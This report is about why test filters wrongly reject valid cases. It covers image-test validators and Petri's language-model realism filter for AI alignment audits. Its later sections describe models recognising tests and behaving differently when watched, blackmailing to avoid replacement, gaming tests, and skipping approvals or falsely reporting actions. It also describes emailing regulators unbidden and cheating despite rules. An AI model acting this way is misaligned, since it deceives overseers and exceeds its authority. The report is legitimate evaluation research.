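A valid image can still cause a false alarm. Most generators start from an image with a known label, such as a 5, and keep that label after making small changes. If the changes turn the 5 into a 6 and it is classified as a 6, the test records a failure even though the classification is correct. A distance filter cannot catch this, because a well-drawn 6 is as close to the training data as a 5.

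People judged 90 per cent of Sinvad's house-number images valid, but only 9 per cent of the valid ones still showed the original digit. Across all five generators, the average was 38 per cent. People judged nearly all the handwritten digits from Sinvad and Feature Perturbations valid, but even there, little more than half still showed the original digit.

Label changes also affect how much harm the false rejections did. Of the 46 valid house numbers from DeepJanus, only 9 per cent, or about four, kept their label. DAIV rejected all 46, so it removed about four misclassifications that the assessors' answers confirm. The classifier may also have been wrong about some of the others, but we can no longer use the expected labels to tell which.

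Of the 75 valid DeepXplore digits, about 92 per cent, or 69, kept their label and so were confirmed misclassifications. DAIV accepted only 10 of the 75, so it must have removed at least 59 of these 69. If all of these images could occur in use, the hidden share for this generator was at least 85 per cent. That assumption is generous for patches of random pixels but fair for a digit on a slightly grey background.

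### Coverage scores and retraining

Agreement with people is one argument for these filters. Another, raised by Dola and colleagues, is that invalid images could make a test set look more thorough than it is. Many test generators try to maximise neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons whose output exceeds a set level in at least one test. In one comparison on a network with 52 neurons, 100 valid images activated 36 of them, and adding 100 invalid images raised the total to 42. A developer aiming for 80 per cent coverage would then have stopped testing, although the valid images alone had reached only 69 per cent.

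The invalid images matched or exceeded the coverage of the valid ones 72 per cent of the time across eight networks, three generators and four coverage measures. Invalid images activate many of the same neurons as real digits because an image classifier usually has no separate part for checking inputs.

But an autoencoder classified the images as valid or invalid, and its classifications are questionable. It rejected an average of 42 per cent of the generated tests. For three of the four digit classifiers, it rejected between 36 and 46 per cent of the images from DLFuzz. When Dola and colleagues replaced it with another generative model, PixelCNN++, the filter rejected every DLFuzz digit. Riccio and Tonella's assessors later judged that every DLFuzz digit they agreed on was valid. The images came from separate runs, but the contrast suggests that many of the "invalid" tests were readable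 digits. If so, some of the extra coverage was legitimate.

Researchers have also used distance to decide which failures to learn from. In *Cats are not fish*, Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) separate errors caused by a weakness in the model from errors on out-of-distribution images, which the model had too little training data to handle. They tested 42 networks on 1.2 million generated images. Retraining that used this distinction beat retraining that ignored it by up to 21.5 per cent.

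In a short follow-up, *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, Berend (2021) set the filter's threshold at the 99th percentile of the training data's scores. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, one test-generation method found 24,646 errors without the filter and 10,983 with it. The number of correctly classified images fell from 1,113 to 425. Errors made up about 96 per cent of the tests in both cases, so a developer who looked only at the failure rate would not have noticed that more than half the errors were missing.

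Berend then retrained the classifier on 10,000 errors. Retraining on errors close to the training data made the classifier 10.05 per cent more accurate on a separate set of errors than retraining on randomly chosen ones. When it was retrained only on out-of-distribution errors, accuracy fell by an average of 54.62 per cent. These results are a good reason not to mix the two groups when retraining, but they don't show that the distant errors were meaningless. A classifier that fails on an unfamiliar but possible image may need more training data, or a limit on where people use it. Developers can only choose between these remedies if they keep the distant errors in a separate file instead of deleting them.

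### Diffusion models and newer validators

Many newer generators use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. These generators produce fewer unrecognisable photographs than older methods, so a distance filter has fewer to reject, but they have not solved the problem of changing labels.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared diffusion models with two older kinds of generator and had 364 people assess the results. They left out distance filters because these check only whether an image resembles the training data. With the smaller of two step sizes, the diffusion model produced 71 pizza images that the classifier got wrong. Two people assessed each image, and both accepted 70 of the 71 as valid; 65 of those still showed pizza. For teddy bears,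 both assessors accepted 79 of 86 images, but only 39 of the 79 still showed a teddy bear. For handwritten digits, both accepted only 20 of 44.

The share of valid images can also be higher in a random sample than among the failures. In *DILLEMA* (2025), a method that uses diffusion and language models to alter existing photographs, people gave the expected label to 299 of 300 randomly chosen images, but judged only 82.7 per cent of the images that the classifier got wrong to be valid. Invalid images are more likely to cause errors, so they are overrepresented among the failures, which engineers study most closely. This supports checking validity among the reported failures rather than in a random sample, though most of those failures were valid.

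Some recent pipelines use the system under test itself as a filter, which is less visible. Maryam and colleagues started a search only from images that the classifier already recognised. For pizza, the diffusion model produced 100 starting images, and the procedure discarded the 27 that the classifier got wrong. Some of these were probably poor pictures, but others may have been good pictures of pizza that exposed a failure before the search had changed anything. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to its ImageNet and driving images.

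Weissl and colleagues measure human judgement more carefully than earlier studies. They ask separately whether an image keeps its label and how realistic it looks, and they report the share of "unsure" answers. People rated their images as up to 90 per cent more realistic than those from competing methods. But Weissl and colleagues count a low share of unsure answers as a success, so a developer who selected generators by this score would favour images that people recognise easily.

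A generator can also have a realism setting built in. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, study truncation, which moves an image's internal code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), where ψ is above 0 and at most 1.

At ψ = 1, truncation changes nothing. Lower values usually produce more typical images with less variety. In one experiment on handwritten digits, each setting had a target of 25 test pairs. People judged 11 pairs valid without truncation and 20 at ψ = 0.6, while a measure of variety fell from 0.194 to 0.152. Lowering ψ further to 0.5 reduced both figures, to 17 valid pairs and a variety of 0.143.

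Merabishvili and colleagues also tried to rescue starting images that failed a first screen, which requires the classifier to give the intended answer with enough confidence. They lowered ψ a little at a time until an image passed. This procedure found 15 valid failures from 161 starting images, and 12 of the 15 came from rescued images. The version without truncation needed 504 starting images to produce 11 valid failures. These numbers are small, and the rescued images are not identical to the ones that the screen rejected. Still, most of the useful tests were only a small change away from images that the screen would have discarded.

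Newer validators improve on a single distance score by learning from people. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) describes one that uses 13 measures of the difference between an original image and its altered version. A classifier learns from human verdicts which alterations are acceptable and sends doubtful cases back to a person. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues tested it on photographs of South Korean power lines, to which a diffusion model had added rain, fog or snow to imitate Canadian weather. Only 54.2 per cent of the labelled images were valid, so testers in this setting clearly need a filter.

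With equal amounts of human labelling, the new validator reached an average accuracy of 97 per cent, at least 12.9 per cent better than the older methods. A threshold on reconstruction error wrongly rejected few valid images here and mainly erred by accepting invalid ones, much as it did on ImageNet. For the new validator to reach 96 per cent accuracy, however, people had to label 19.5 per cent of the power-line images and 48.8 per cent of those in a second, public data set.

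When people judge which images are valid, they also decide what gets tested. Ghobari and colleagues give a white-out as an example of an invalid image, because even an expert could not see a damaged part through the snow. Leaving such an image out of an accuracy score for finding damage makes sense, but white-outs happen in Canada, and an operator would want to know whether the system flags the blocked view or classifies the equipment as undamaged. In the public data set, labellers had at most 200 milliseconds per image, so they could have marked an image invalid because it needed a longer look. As in the 2022 study, the team dropped images on which the labellers disagreed, about 13 per cent of the power-line set.

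A developer's tolerance for false rejections should depend on what the images are for. *Gen-n-Val* (2025) describes a pipeline that generates training images and checks them with a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text. An audit of 300 accepted and 300 rejected images found that 5.7 per cent of the acceptances and 32 per cent of the rejections were wrong. The model rejected one image of a cracked egg because it did not show an "intact object". The developers kept the filter strict because a bad training image usually does more harm than the loss of a good one. In a test set, the cracked egg might be more useful than a whole one, since a classifier trained only on whole eggs could get it wrong.

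## Filters that ask a language model whether a scenario looks real

Testers who generate conversations can ask a language model whether an exchange looks real, instead of measuring its distance from known data. Unlike an autoencoder, the language model can take meaning into account, but its judgments also depend on its assumptions about how people use AI. Petri, the auditing tool used for some of Petrova and Burden's scenarios, has such a filter.

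### How Petri builds and checks a scenario

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the nonprofit Meridian Labs took over its development in May 2026.

An audit starts from a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. One seed describes a user near the start of a manic episode who wants support for destructive plans. A language model called the auditor then writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot) and the user's messages. It also defines the tools that the model being tested, called the target, can use, and makes up the replies when the target calls them. No real user, mailbox or database is involved. If the target refuses, the auditor can roll the conversation back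 and try another approach. Afterwards, a judge model scores the transcript for various kinds of misbehaviour.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that an auditor improvising a scenario without enough guidance may define suspiciously convenient tools, return obviously fake replies or fail to act like a real user.

Version 2.0, released in January 2026, added a realism classifier to catch such mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a language model checks each auditor turn before the target sees it and asks for a rewrite if the turn looks too implausible. The current version, described in Meridian Labs' *Approvals*, scores each message, tool reply or system prompt from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.6, or another threshold the tester has chosen, the auditor receives an explanation of what gave the test away and tries again.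 If the classifier doesn't produce a valid score, the turn goes through. The filter is off by default, according to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*.

The classifier receives the conversation so far, the target's tools, the proposed turn and the seed. It marks the turn down for placeholder names such as John Doe, suspiciously round numbers, documents that are too tidy and any mention of testing. These are sensible signs of a fake scenario, but they also appear in real work. For example, many company databases contain leftover test accounts, and an agent that sends a real payment to one has made a mistake.

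Small error rates also add up, because the classifier checks every turn. If it wrongly flags 2 per cent of sound turns, independently of one another, an audit with 30 auditor turns (the default maximum) has about a 45 per cent chance (1 − 0.98³⁰) of at least one unnecessary rewrite, though many such rewrites would do no harm.

The filter makes models less likely to remark that they are being tested. Anthropic ran Petri on ten target models with and without the filter. On Claude models, the filter alone reduced such remarks by a median of 37.2 per cent, manual improvements to the seeds reduced them by 21.7 per cent, and the two together reduced them by 47.3 per cent. Anthropic expected the filter to have some effect on awareness that models don't express, but had no concrete evidence of how large.

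### Cues from the task and cues from the environment

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute distinguish two reasons a model may recognise a test. One is the task itself, such as a request to help retrain the model's own successor. The other is the simulated environment, including the user's behaviour and the tools' replies.

Anthropic designed the classifier to distinguish task cues from environment cues. Unusual authority, access to sensitive information and conflicting goals are task cues. Many seeds need these to trigger the behaviour under test, so the classifier should ignore them. Inconsistent tool replies and implausible users are environment cues, which a test doesn't need.

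Anthropic counts an "obviously planted" honeypot, an opportunity to misbehave that the tester has set up, as an environment cue. But the seed often requires such an opportunity, so the classifier has to distinguish acceptable honeypots from those that are too obvious. Anthropic acknowledges that the boundary is not always clear and that the classifier sometimes flags too much or too little.

Souly and colleagues separated the two kinds of cue. They collected real sessions in which the institute's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model summarise the task in each. An improved version of Petri, with a system prompt and tools modelled on Claude Code, then simulated the same tasks. Because the tasks matched, only differences in the environment could reveal which session was simulated. Most of the models tested did worse than chance at identifying the simulated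 session, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time.

The result was different for scenarios that gave the target an opportunity to sabotage safety research. All the models judged these to be more test-like than the real sessions, and their reasoning often mentioned the high stakes. A filter that removed the features that made these scenarios look like tests would have to remove the high stakes, which would defeat the purpose of the test.

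Souly and colleagues think task cues may be unavoidable, because many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. They also argue that these cues don't necessarily invalidate a test. If the same tasks came up in real use, the model would presumably be just as suspicious, so its behaviour in the test would still be representative.

### The realism win rate

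To compare ways of making audits realistic, researchers need a measure of how realistic an audit is. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, use the realism win rate. A judge model receives two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and has to say which is more realistic. The researchers repeat this with many real transcripts and calculate

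realism win rate = pairs in which the judge picks the audit as more realistic / all pairs.

Suppose a judge compares one audit with each of 25 real coding sessions and takes the audit for the real one in 3 pairs. The audit's win rate is 3/25, or 12 per cent. A judge that could not tell audits from real sessions would average about 50 per cent. The rate can go higher because a judge can find the imitation more convincing than the original. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a win rate of 66 per cent for ordinary Petri audits when the judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

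Kissane and colleagues applied the measure to 50 audits in which a coding agent had to fix a bug without changing the tests. The tests included one that no correct fix could pass. Ordinary Petri audits had an average win rate of 4.6 per cent. The average rose to 32.8 per cent when the auditor could copy from real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

These materials helped much less in a scenario where the target learns that a newer model will replace it and can prevent the shutdown. With the real materials alone, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the seed to be more detailed and realistic raised it to 15.0 per cent, and adding the materials as well raised it to 19.3 per cent. The judge apparently found the scenario unrealistic mostly because of the situation itself.

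Newer models are better at telling audits from real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues had each target model act as its own judge, and ordinary audits had win rates of 10 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1 per cent with GPT-5.5. In their coding audits of GPT-5.5, Petri's realism filter did not raise the rate above 1 per cent. The filter may stop a model from remarking on a test, but the model can still tell the transcript from a real one when it compares the two.

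### Real conversations that look like tests

A low win rate could mean that the audit is a poor imitation, or that the judge tends to rate that kind of situation as unrealistic even when it is real. Kissane and colleagues checked this by pairing real transcripts with each other. They used 10 coding sessions and 20 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs. Ten of the WildChat conversations involved misuse or harmful requests, and the other ten involved users in unusual or vulnerable situations.

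One transcript in each pair has to be judged less realistic, so some real conversations will always lose, but it is useful to know which ones lose most often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the harmful conversations least realistic, the coding sessions most realistic, and those with vulnerable users in between. When it instead rated single transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), it sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

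This is the most direct evidence that a language-model filter can reject real situations. Such a filter would tend to remove scenarios where people ask for help with something harmful and, to a lesser extent, scenarios where people are in distress or in strange circumstances. Safety testers are often looking for these cases.

A filter could hide a large share of failures even if it removed few scenarios. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 realistic test conversations are routine and 100 contain harmful requests, and that the target fails in 1 per cent of the routine ones and 10 per cent of the harmful ones, for a total of 19 failures. If the filter accepts 90 per cent of the routine conversations and half of the harmful ones, whether or not the target fails, it removes 14 per cent of the test set but hides an average of 5.9 failures, or 31 per cent.

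These acceptance rates are invented. Petri's filter may do better because its classifier is given the seed and must judge each turn in light of it, so it may accept a harmful request when the seed calls for one. Anthropic does not report how often the classifier accepts such requests.

The bias also depends on which model is the judge. It was weaker in Gemini 3 Pro, and Kissane and colleagues conclude that different features lead different models to judge a scenario unrealistic. A filter could therefore avoid some false rejections by using a second judge from another company and removing only scenarios that both judges find unrealistic.

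Models seem to voice such suspicions much less often when nobody asks. Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of real harmful conversations and let them answer normally. The models mentioned being tested only about 1 per cent of the time, so removing harmful requests would probably do little to prevent such remarks, at least in short exchanges. The models may have had suspicions they did not express, and longer conversations could give them more reason for doubt.

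### How much the verdict depends on presentation

Experiments from March and April 2026 show that a judge's choice can depend on which transcript it sees first. Researchers paired ten Petri audits, half about resisting shutdown and half about tampering with monitoring, with ten real WildChat conversations, and showed the judges each pair in both orders. Sonnet 4.5 picked the audit as more realistic 30 to 43 percentage points more often when the audit came second. For Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points.

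For Sonnet 4.5, changing the order of the transcripts therefore had at least as large an effect as using real system prompts and codebases, which raised the win rate by 28 points in Kissane and colleagues' audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues balance the order so that it favours neither side on average, but the verdict on any one pair can still depend on which transcript came first.

In the same experiments, the judges rated each transcript separately from 0 to 10. No audit had a higher average score than any of the real conversations, so going by these scores, the audits' win rate should have been zero. When the judges compared audits with real conversations directly, the win rates, averaged over both orders, were 28 to 45 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4 to 7 per cent for Opus 4.5. Judges that recognised an audit when they saw it alone were often less certain when they compared it with a real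 conversation.

Separate ratings distinguished the audits from the real conversations perfectly, but this doesn't show that they are better for filtering. The researchers had chosen real conversations about complex technical tasks, which could not reveal a bias against harmful requests. The real conversations were also shorter than the audits, which may have made them easier to recognise.

In Kissane and colleagues' data, separate ratings also clustered around a few values, often near the extremes. If the scores in Petri's filter cluster the same way, moving the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 may change very little, and a tester would have no easy way to make the filter slightly more lenient.

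Ahlqvist and colleagues found further signs that realism is not a single fixed quantity. Putting the system prompt before the conversation instead of after it changed the win rates, especially with Opus 4.7 as the judge. In some cases the results were circular, as if transcript A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Such verdicts don't rank the transcripts, so no cut-off can be consistent with them.

Comparisons between methods were more stable. When GPT-5.5 judged the coding audits of Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 judged those of GPT-5.5, the win rates changed but the same combination of methods still came first. A language-model judge may therefore be good enough to show which of two generators produces more realistic scenarios on average. A filter also needs the judge to be right about individual scenarios, because it acts on the verdict for each one.

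### Realistic messages in an unrealistic story

Petri's classifier approves or rejects one turn at a time, but an audit can look artificial even if every turn is convincing. One experiment gave the auditor a tool for writing more realistic user messages, based on a language model that had seen many real WildChat prompts. The audits tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The tool raised the win rate of the first user message from 23 to 47 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but did not improve the win rate of the complete audits.

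The judge's explanations show why. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7 per cent of cases with the tool and 21 per cent without it. But it still often cited the harmful nature of the situation and a story that developed too neatly. A person in a real crisis seldom presents the problem in well-ordered steps that test the chatbot's judgement.

When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, it often cited harmful content but rarely a neat story. So a filter for neat stories would probably remove few real conversations, while a filter for harm would remove many. However, the filter has to review the whole conversation to recognise a neat story, and by then it is too late to rewrite individual messages.

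Realistic materials can also create new problems. In Kissane and colleagues' coding audits, the judge was much less likely to flag a session as too clean when the auditor had real codebases to work from. But it flagged inconsistent tool replies slightly more often, probably because the auditor had to keep track of a more complicated environment.

Ahlqvist and colleagues re-enacted 50 real coding sessions from the user's first message, so the audit and the original had the same task. Even with the best single method for each model, the win rate stayed below 20 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues had found similar re-enactments almost indistinguishable from real sessions, but with older models and a different set-up. Newer models may easily detect environment cues that older models miss, so a filter that relies on an older model as judge will miss those cues.

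### When rewriting changes the test

A threshold only requires each turn to be realistic enough, whereas critique refinement, a method from Ahlqvist and colleagues, tries to make every turn as realistic as possible. The auditor drafts a turn, a copy of the target model criticises it, and the auditor revises it. Another copy of the target then picks the version that looks more like real use. In the main experiment, the auditor put four drafts at a time through two rounds of revision each and used the overall winner.

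The method raised the win rate from 10 to 26 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, from 2 to 7 per cent for Opus 4.8 and from 1 to 6 per cent for GPT-5.5. It also changed which kinds of misbehaviour the audits found.

But the audits followed their seeds less closely. A judge model rated how faithfully each audit carried out its seed instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and fell modestly for the other models. In two of the GPT-5.5 audits, the target did routine work until the turn limit and never reached the situation the seed described. These audits might look realistic, but they tested nothing the seed asked for. This kind of loss is easy to overlook because the number of completed audits stays the same.

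The critic caused most of the decline. Ahlqvist and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, on ten seeds where the problem was severe. The audits became faithful again only when Opus 4.8 was the critic. GPT-5.5 had mentioned the seed's specific aim in about 9 per cent of its critiques, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 4.8. Giving a realism judge access to the seed, as Petri's filter does, is therefore not enough if the judge rarely uses it.

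Realism and faithfulness to the seed don't always conflict, though, because win rates also improved among audits that stayed about as close to their seeds as before. Developers could score rewrites on both and send back any that become more realistic by dropping what the test was meant to check.

### Ratings of driving scenarios

In *Reality Bites*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) also asked language models whether simulated traffic scenarios were realistic. They took 64 scenarios from DeepScenario, a public data set whose generator enforces realistic constraints, such as a safe distance between a newly added vehicle and other objects. They made 512 variants by changing one vehicle's position, rotation, velocity or angular velocity by 1 per cent, and replayed every variant to check that it was still realistic. Each model then judged each scenario ten times from a description of the road, the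 weather and the two vehicles' movements.

All 576 scenarios were realistic by this standard, so every "unrealistic" verdict was a false rejection. A follow-up, *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), repeated the test with newer models and the same original scenarios.

| Model | Study | Verdicts of "realistic" | False rejections |
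|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2024 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| Llama2-13B | 2024 | 65.7% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 2024 | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 61.3% | 38.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 79.7% | 20.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2025 | 73.6% | 26.4% |

GPT-5 rejected almost twice as many of the realistic scenarios as the much older GPT-3.5. But the tests contained no unrealistic scenarios, so a program that always answered "realistic" would have scored 100 per cent. GPT-5 may be better at catching impossible traffic, so it is not necessarily the worse judge overall. The models also had to work from lists of coordinates at half-second intervals, and might have done better with video.

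Wu and colleagues also measured whether a model's verdict stays the same after the 1 per cent changes. They count the correct verdicts on a scenario and on its variant. The robustness score is the average of the two counts plus the smaller count, minus the difference between the counts. If a model accepts the original 8 times out of 10 and the variant 6 times, the score is 7 + 6 − 2 = 11. Scores can range from −5 to 20.

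GPT-5 scored 16.87 on one road and 7.16 on another. It scored 13.39 for sunny days and 8.66 for rainy nights, while Llama2-13B scored 6.79 for sunny days and 13.55 for rainy nights. A developer who switched judges could therefore unintentionally change the mix of weather in the test set.

Wu and colleagues suggest using the robustness score to guide scenario generation, so that a generator produces more scenarios that the judge reliably accepts. With GPT-5 as the judge, this would probably favour sunny days over rainy nights, when a car's cameras are likely to work less well.

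## What more realistic audits find and miss

A realism judge whose rejections are oddly skewed does little harm if audits find the same failures no matter which scenarios it rejects. Several teams have tested this by making audits more realistic and comparing the misbehaviour found before and after. The results varied by model, and in the most detailed experiment both the amount and the kinds of failure changed.

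### Opportunities that the target misses

For the Petri 2.0 comparison, Anthropic used two auditors (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1) and three judges, each of which scored every transcript. Besides the realism filter, Anthropic tested rewritten seeds, which gave people and places specific names and dropped wording that implied a lack of oversight. The new seeds also made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious by moving them later in the conversation. On Claude models, the filter and the new seeds together nearly halved remarks about being tested.

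Most targets misbehaved about as often as before. The main exception was unprompted initiative, meaning surprising, high-impact actions that nobody asked for. It fell for several models, especially with both changes in place. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers thought this was probably because the opportunity to act now came late and among mundane material, so some targets missed or ignored it.

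Such a fall in the failure rate can happen without any improvement in behaviour. Suppose a target notices the opportunity in 90 of 100 audits and misuses it in a fifth of those, giving 18 failures. In 100 more realistic audits, it notices the opportunity only 50 times and again misuses it in a fifth of those, giving 10 failures. The failure rate drops from 18 to 10 per cent, although the model is as inclined to misbehave as before. To see this, a tester has to record how often the target noticed the opportunity and divide the number of failures by that count.

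The lower figure may still be the better estimate of how the model behaves in deployment, since it would miss many subtle opportunities there too. But a tester who wants to know what the model does once it notices an opportunity now has 50 informative audits instead of 90.

Anthropic's advice on writing seeds allows odder ideas than the filter does. Anthropic recommends starting with a wide range of situations, including edge cases and out-of-distribution ones, that "don't need to be immediately plausible", then dropping ideas that are redundant, unclear about what they measure or unlikely to be informative. An unlikely scenario can meet these criteria because they select for relevance.

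### An opportunity that the target cannot miss

The coding audits by Kissane and colleagues avoid missed opportunities because every target runs into the test that no correct fix can pass. A target that games the tests is reward hacking, or getting credit for a task without doing it. Sonnet 4.5 was both auditor and target.

Real system prompts, tools and codebases made these audits much more realistic but did not significantly change Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking. The rate rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, but the margin of error was large.

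This is some evidence that realistic materials don't hide failures, but 50 audits per condition can reveal only large changes. If a target hacked the tests about half the time, chance alone could produce a difference of almost 20 percentage points between two sets of 50. The judge also still recognised the audits about two times in three. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99 per cent sure whether it is in a test. An audit could then become much more realistic without changing what the model does.

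Souly and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 for a more serious failure, sabotage of safety research, and found none. A language-model grader flagged some transcripts, but every flagged transcript that people checked was a false alarm. The improved set-up was more realistic than ordinary Petri, and Sonnet 4.5 judged it less like a test in 74 per cent of comparisons. Because the audit found no sabotage, it can't show whether the added realism removed any failures. Souly and colleagues also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it.

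### Different failures from the same seeds

The critique refinement experiment has the most detail on individual failures. In it, a copy of the target criticises each auditor turn, and the auditor then revises that turn. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran 149 seeds on four targets, and two judge models gave each transcript a "concerning" score for misbehaviour in general. The more realistic audits scored higher than ordinary ones for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but lower for GPT-5.5.

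The changes were modest. The original version of the method used eleven rounds of revision per turn and a single judge. With that version, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.23 to 0.36 for Haiku 4.5, from 0.10 to 0.18 for Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.14 to 0.16 for Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.7 increase could be due to chance.

The audits of all four targets became longer, more gradual and less overt, but the targets responded differently. Sonnet 4.6 typically refused the openly harmful requests in the ordinary audits. In the realistic ones, the harm was part of routine work for a plausible employer or came after the user had built some rapport, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with it, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. Both Claude models also abandoned their assessment after a single pushback from a sympathetic user. Opus 4.8 skipped approval steps and reported actions it had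 not performed, and the longer audits gave it more opportunities to do both.

GPT-5.5's score in ordinary audits came largely from drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it had documents showing wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human. The realistic audits never combined all three conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the company instead. In ordinary audits it was also the target most willing to comply with blunt harmful requests. The realistic audits replaced these with subtler requests, which swayed the two Claude models but not GPT-5.5. Its score fell even in audits that stayed close to their seeds, so drift off the subject doesn't explain the whole drop.

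At least some of the failures that vanished are genuine. People make blunt harmful requests in the real conversations in WildChat, so a developer who ran only the realistic audits of GPT-5.5 would miss a weakness that users can trigger. The emails to regulators are harder to classify. An employee can find proof of fraud, be told to drop it and have nobody to turn to, but the scenario had closed off most of the alternatives, and it is debatable whether a better response was available.

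The failures that appeared look genuine too, because similar ones occur in real work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that about 2 per cent involved severe misreporting of success and about 2 per cent involved severe evasion of monitoring. Some agents merged code into the main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Opus 4.8 behaved in much the same way in the realistic audits, where it made false reports and skipped approvals.

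Ahlqvist and colleagues also changed only the surroundings, by running the target inside its developer's own coding program, such as Claude Code. On 12 coding seeds and 12 rewordings of them, concerning scores rose slightly for most targets and fell slightly for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The largest change was for Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose score rose from 0.31 to 0.41. Its realism win rate rose only from 1 to 3 per cent, so it could still tell nearly every audit from a real session. The extra misbehaviour therefore probably has little to do with the model mistaking the audit for real use. It may come from the real program's instructions and tools, which give the target different things to do.

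### One audit against the worst of eight

Critique refinement is expensive, and the same money could pay for more attempts. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared the two on 50 seeds. They gave the ordinary auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it roll the conversation back and try something else, producing several branches per audit. They scored every branch and selected the one with the most concerning behaviour. For all three targets in this comparison, that branch scored higher than both an ordinary audit and a critique-refined one, but was much less realistic. Even when they selected the most realistic branch, its win rate for Sonnet 4.6 was 18 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for critique refinement.

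This result compares the worst of several branches with a single critique-refined audit. The worst of several will usually look bad, so the result may not mean that unrealistic audits bring out worse behaviour. The table shows how large this effect could be if the branches were independent. The third column assumes that each branch has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious failure. The last column assumes that the target behaves identically in every branch and that the judge's scores vary only by random, normally distributed errors.

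| Target | Median number of branches | Chance of a serious failure in at least one branch | Expected excess of the highest score over the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 57% | 1.4 standard deviations |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 | 61% | 1.5 standard deviations |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 41% | 1.2 standard deviations |

These figures are only a rough guide because real branches are not independent. They can share an opening, and the auditor learns from earlier attempts. The selected branches were also three to five times as long as ordinary audits, which gave the target more chances to do something wrong.

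The comparison is still fair for a developer with a fixed budget who wants to find as many failures as possible, and using more branches worked better. But it doesn't show whether an unrealistic turn provokes worse behaviour than a realistic one. Testing that would require comparing average branches, or running eight critique-refined audits per seed and taking the worst of them.

Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend more branches for current models, which they think rarely appear to game evaluations. For developers who worry that a model does, they recommend critique refinement. But to follow this advice, a developer has to know beforehand whether the model games evaluations.

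### When the target takes the test for a puzzle

The best argument for filtering is that many of the failures in unrealistic audits, which this report has so far counted as failures, may not be real ones. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied how Gemini behaves when it identifies a situation as contrived, using three sets of tests that they chose because Gemini's results were striking. They used a language model to read Gemini's full reasoning and record what kind of situation Gemini had inferred it was in.

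Gemini's rate of unethical actions was hardly lower in the runs where it clearly reasoned that the scenario was artificial. Among those runs, it acted unethically less often when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more often when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a part in a simulation. One test was a variant of a well-known blackmail scenario, in which the AI has learned that the executive about to erase it is having an affair. In one run, Gemini reasoned that the affair, the strict deadline and the unreachable chief executive were "a classic puzzle setup" and that blackmail was the solution.

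If Gemini treats a test as a game, its response is weak evidence of what it would do to a real executive. Google DeepMind concludes that such tests often can't establish even an upper or a lower limit on the rate of misbehaviour in use. The true rate could be higher than the tests show, because the model behaves well when it recognises a safety test, or lower, because it plays along with fiction. A filter that removed the deadline and the unreachable chief executive would remove false alarms caused by playing along.

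These results are correlations, and the researchers say they have no direct evidence that reading a task as a puzzle causes the behaviour. The behaviour also isn't always excusable when the task really is a puzzle. In another test, Gemini had 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, with hints that pointed the wrong way 30 per cent of the time. The instructions forbade cheating, but Gemini often looked up the answer or got round the rules in some other way, even in a version that allowed it to give up. A model that slips easily into solving puzzles may also do so at work when a real problem resembles one.

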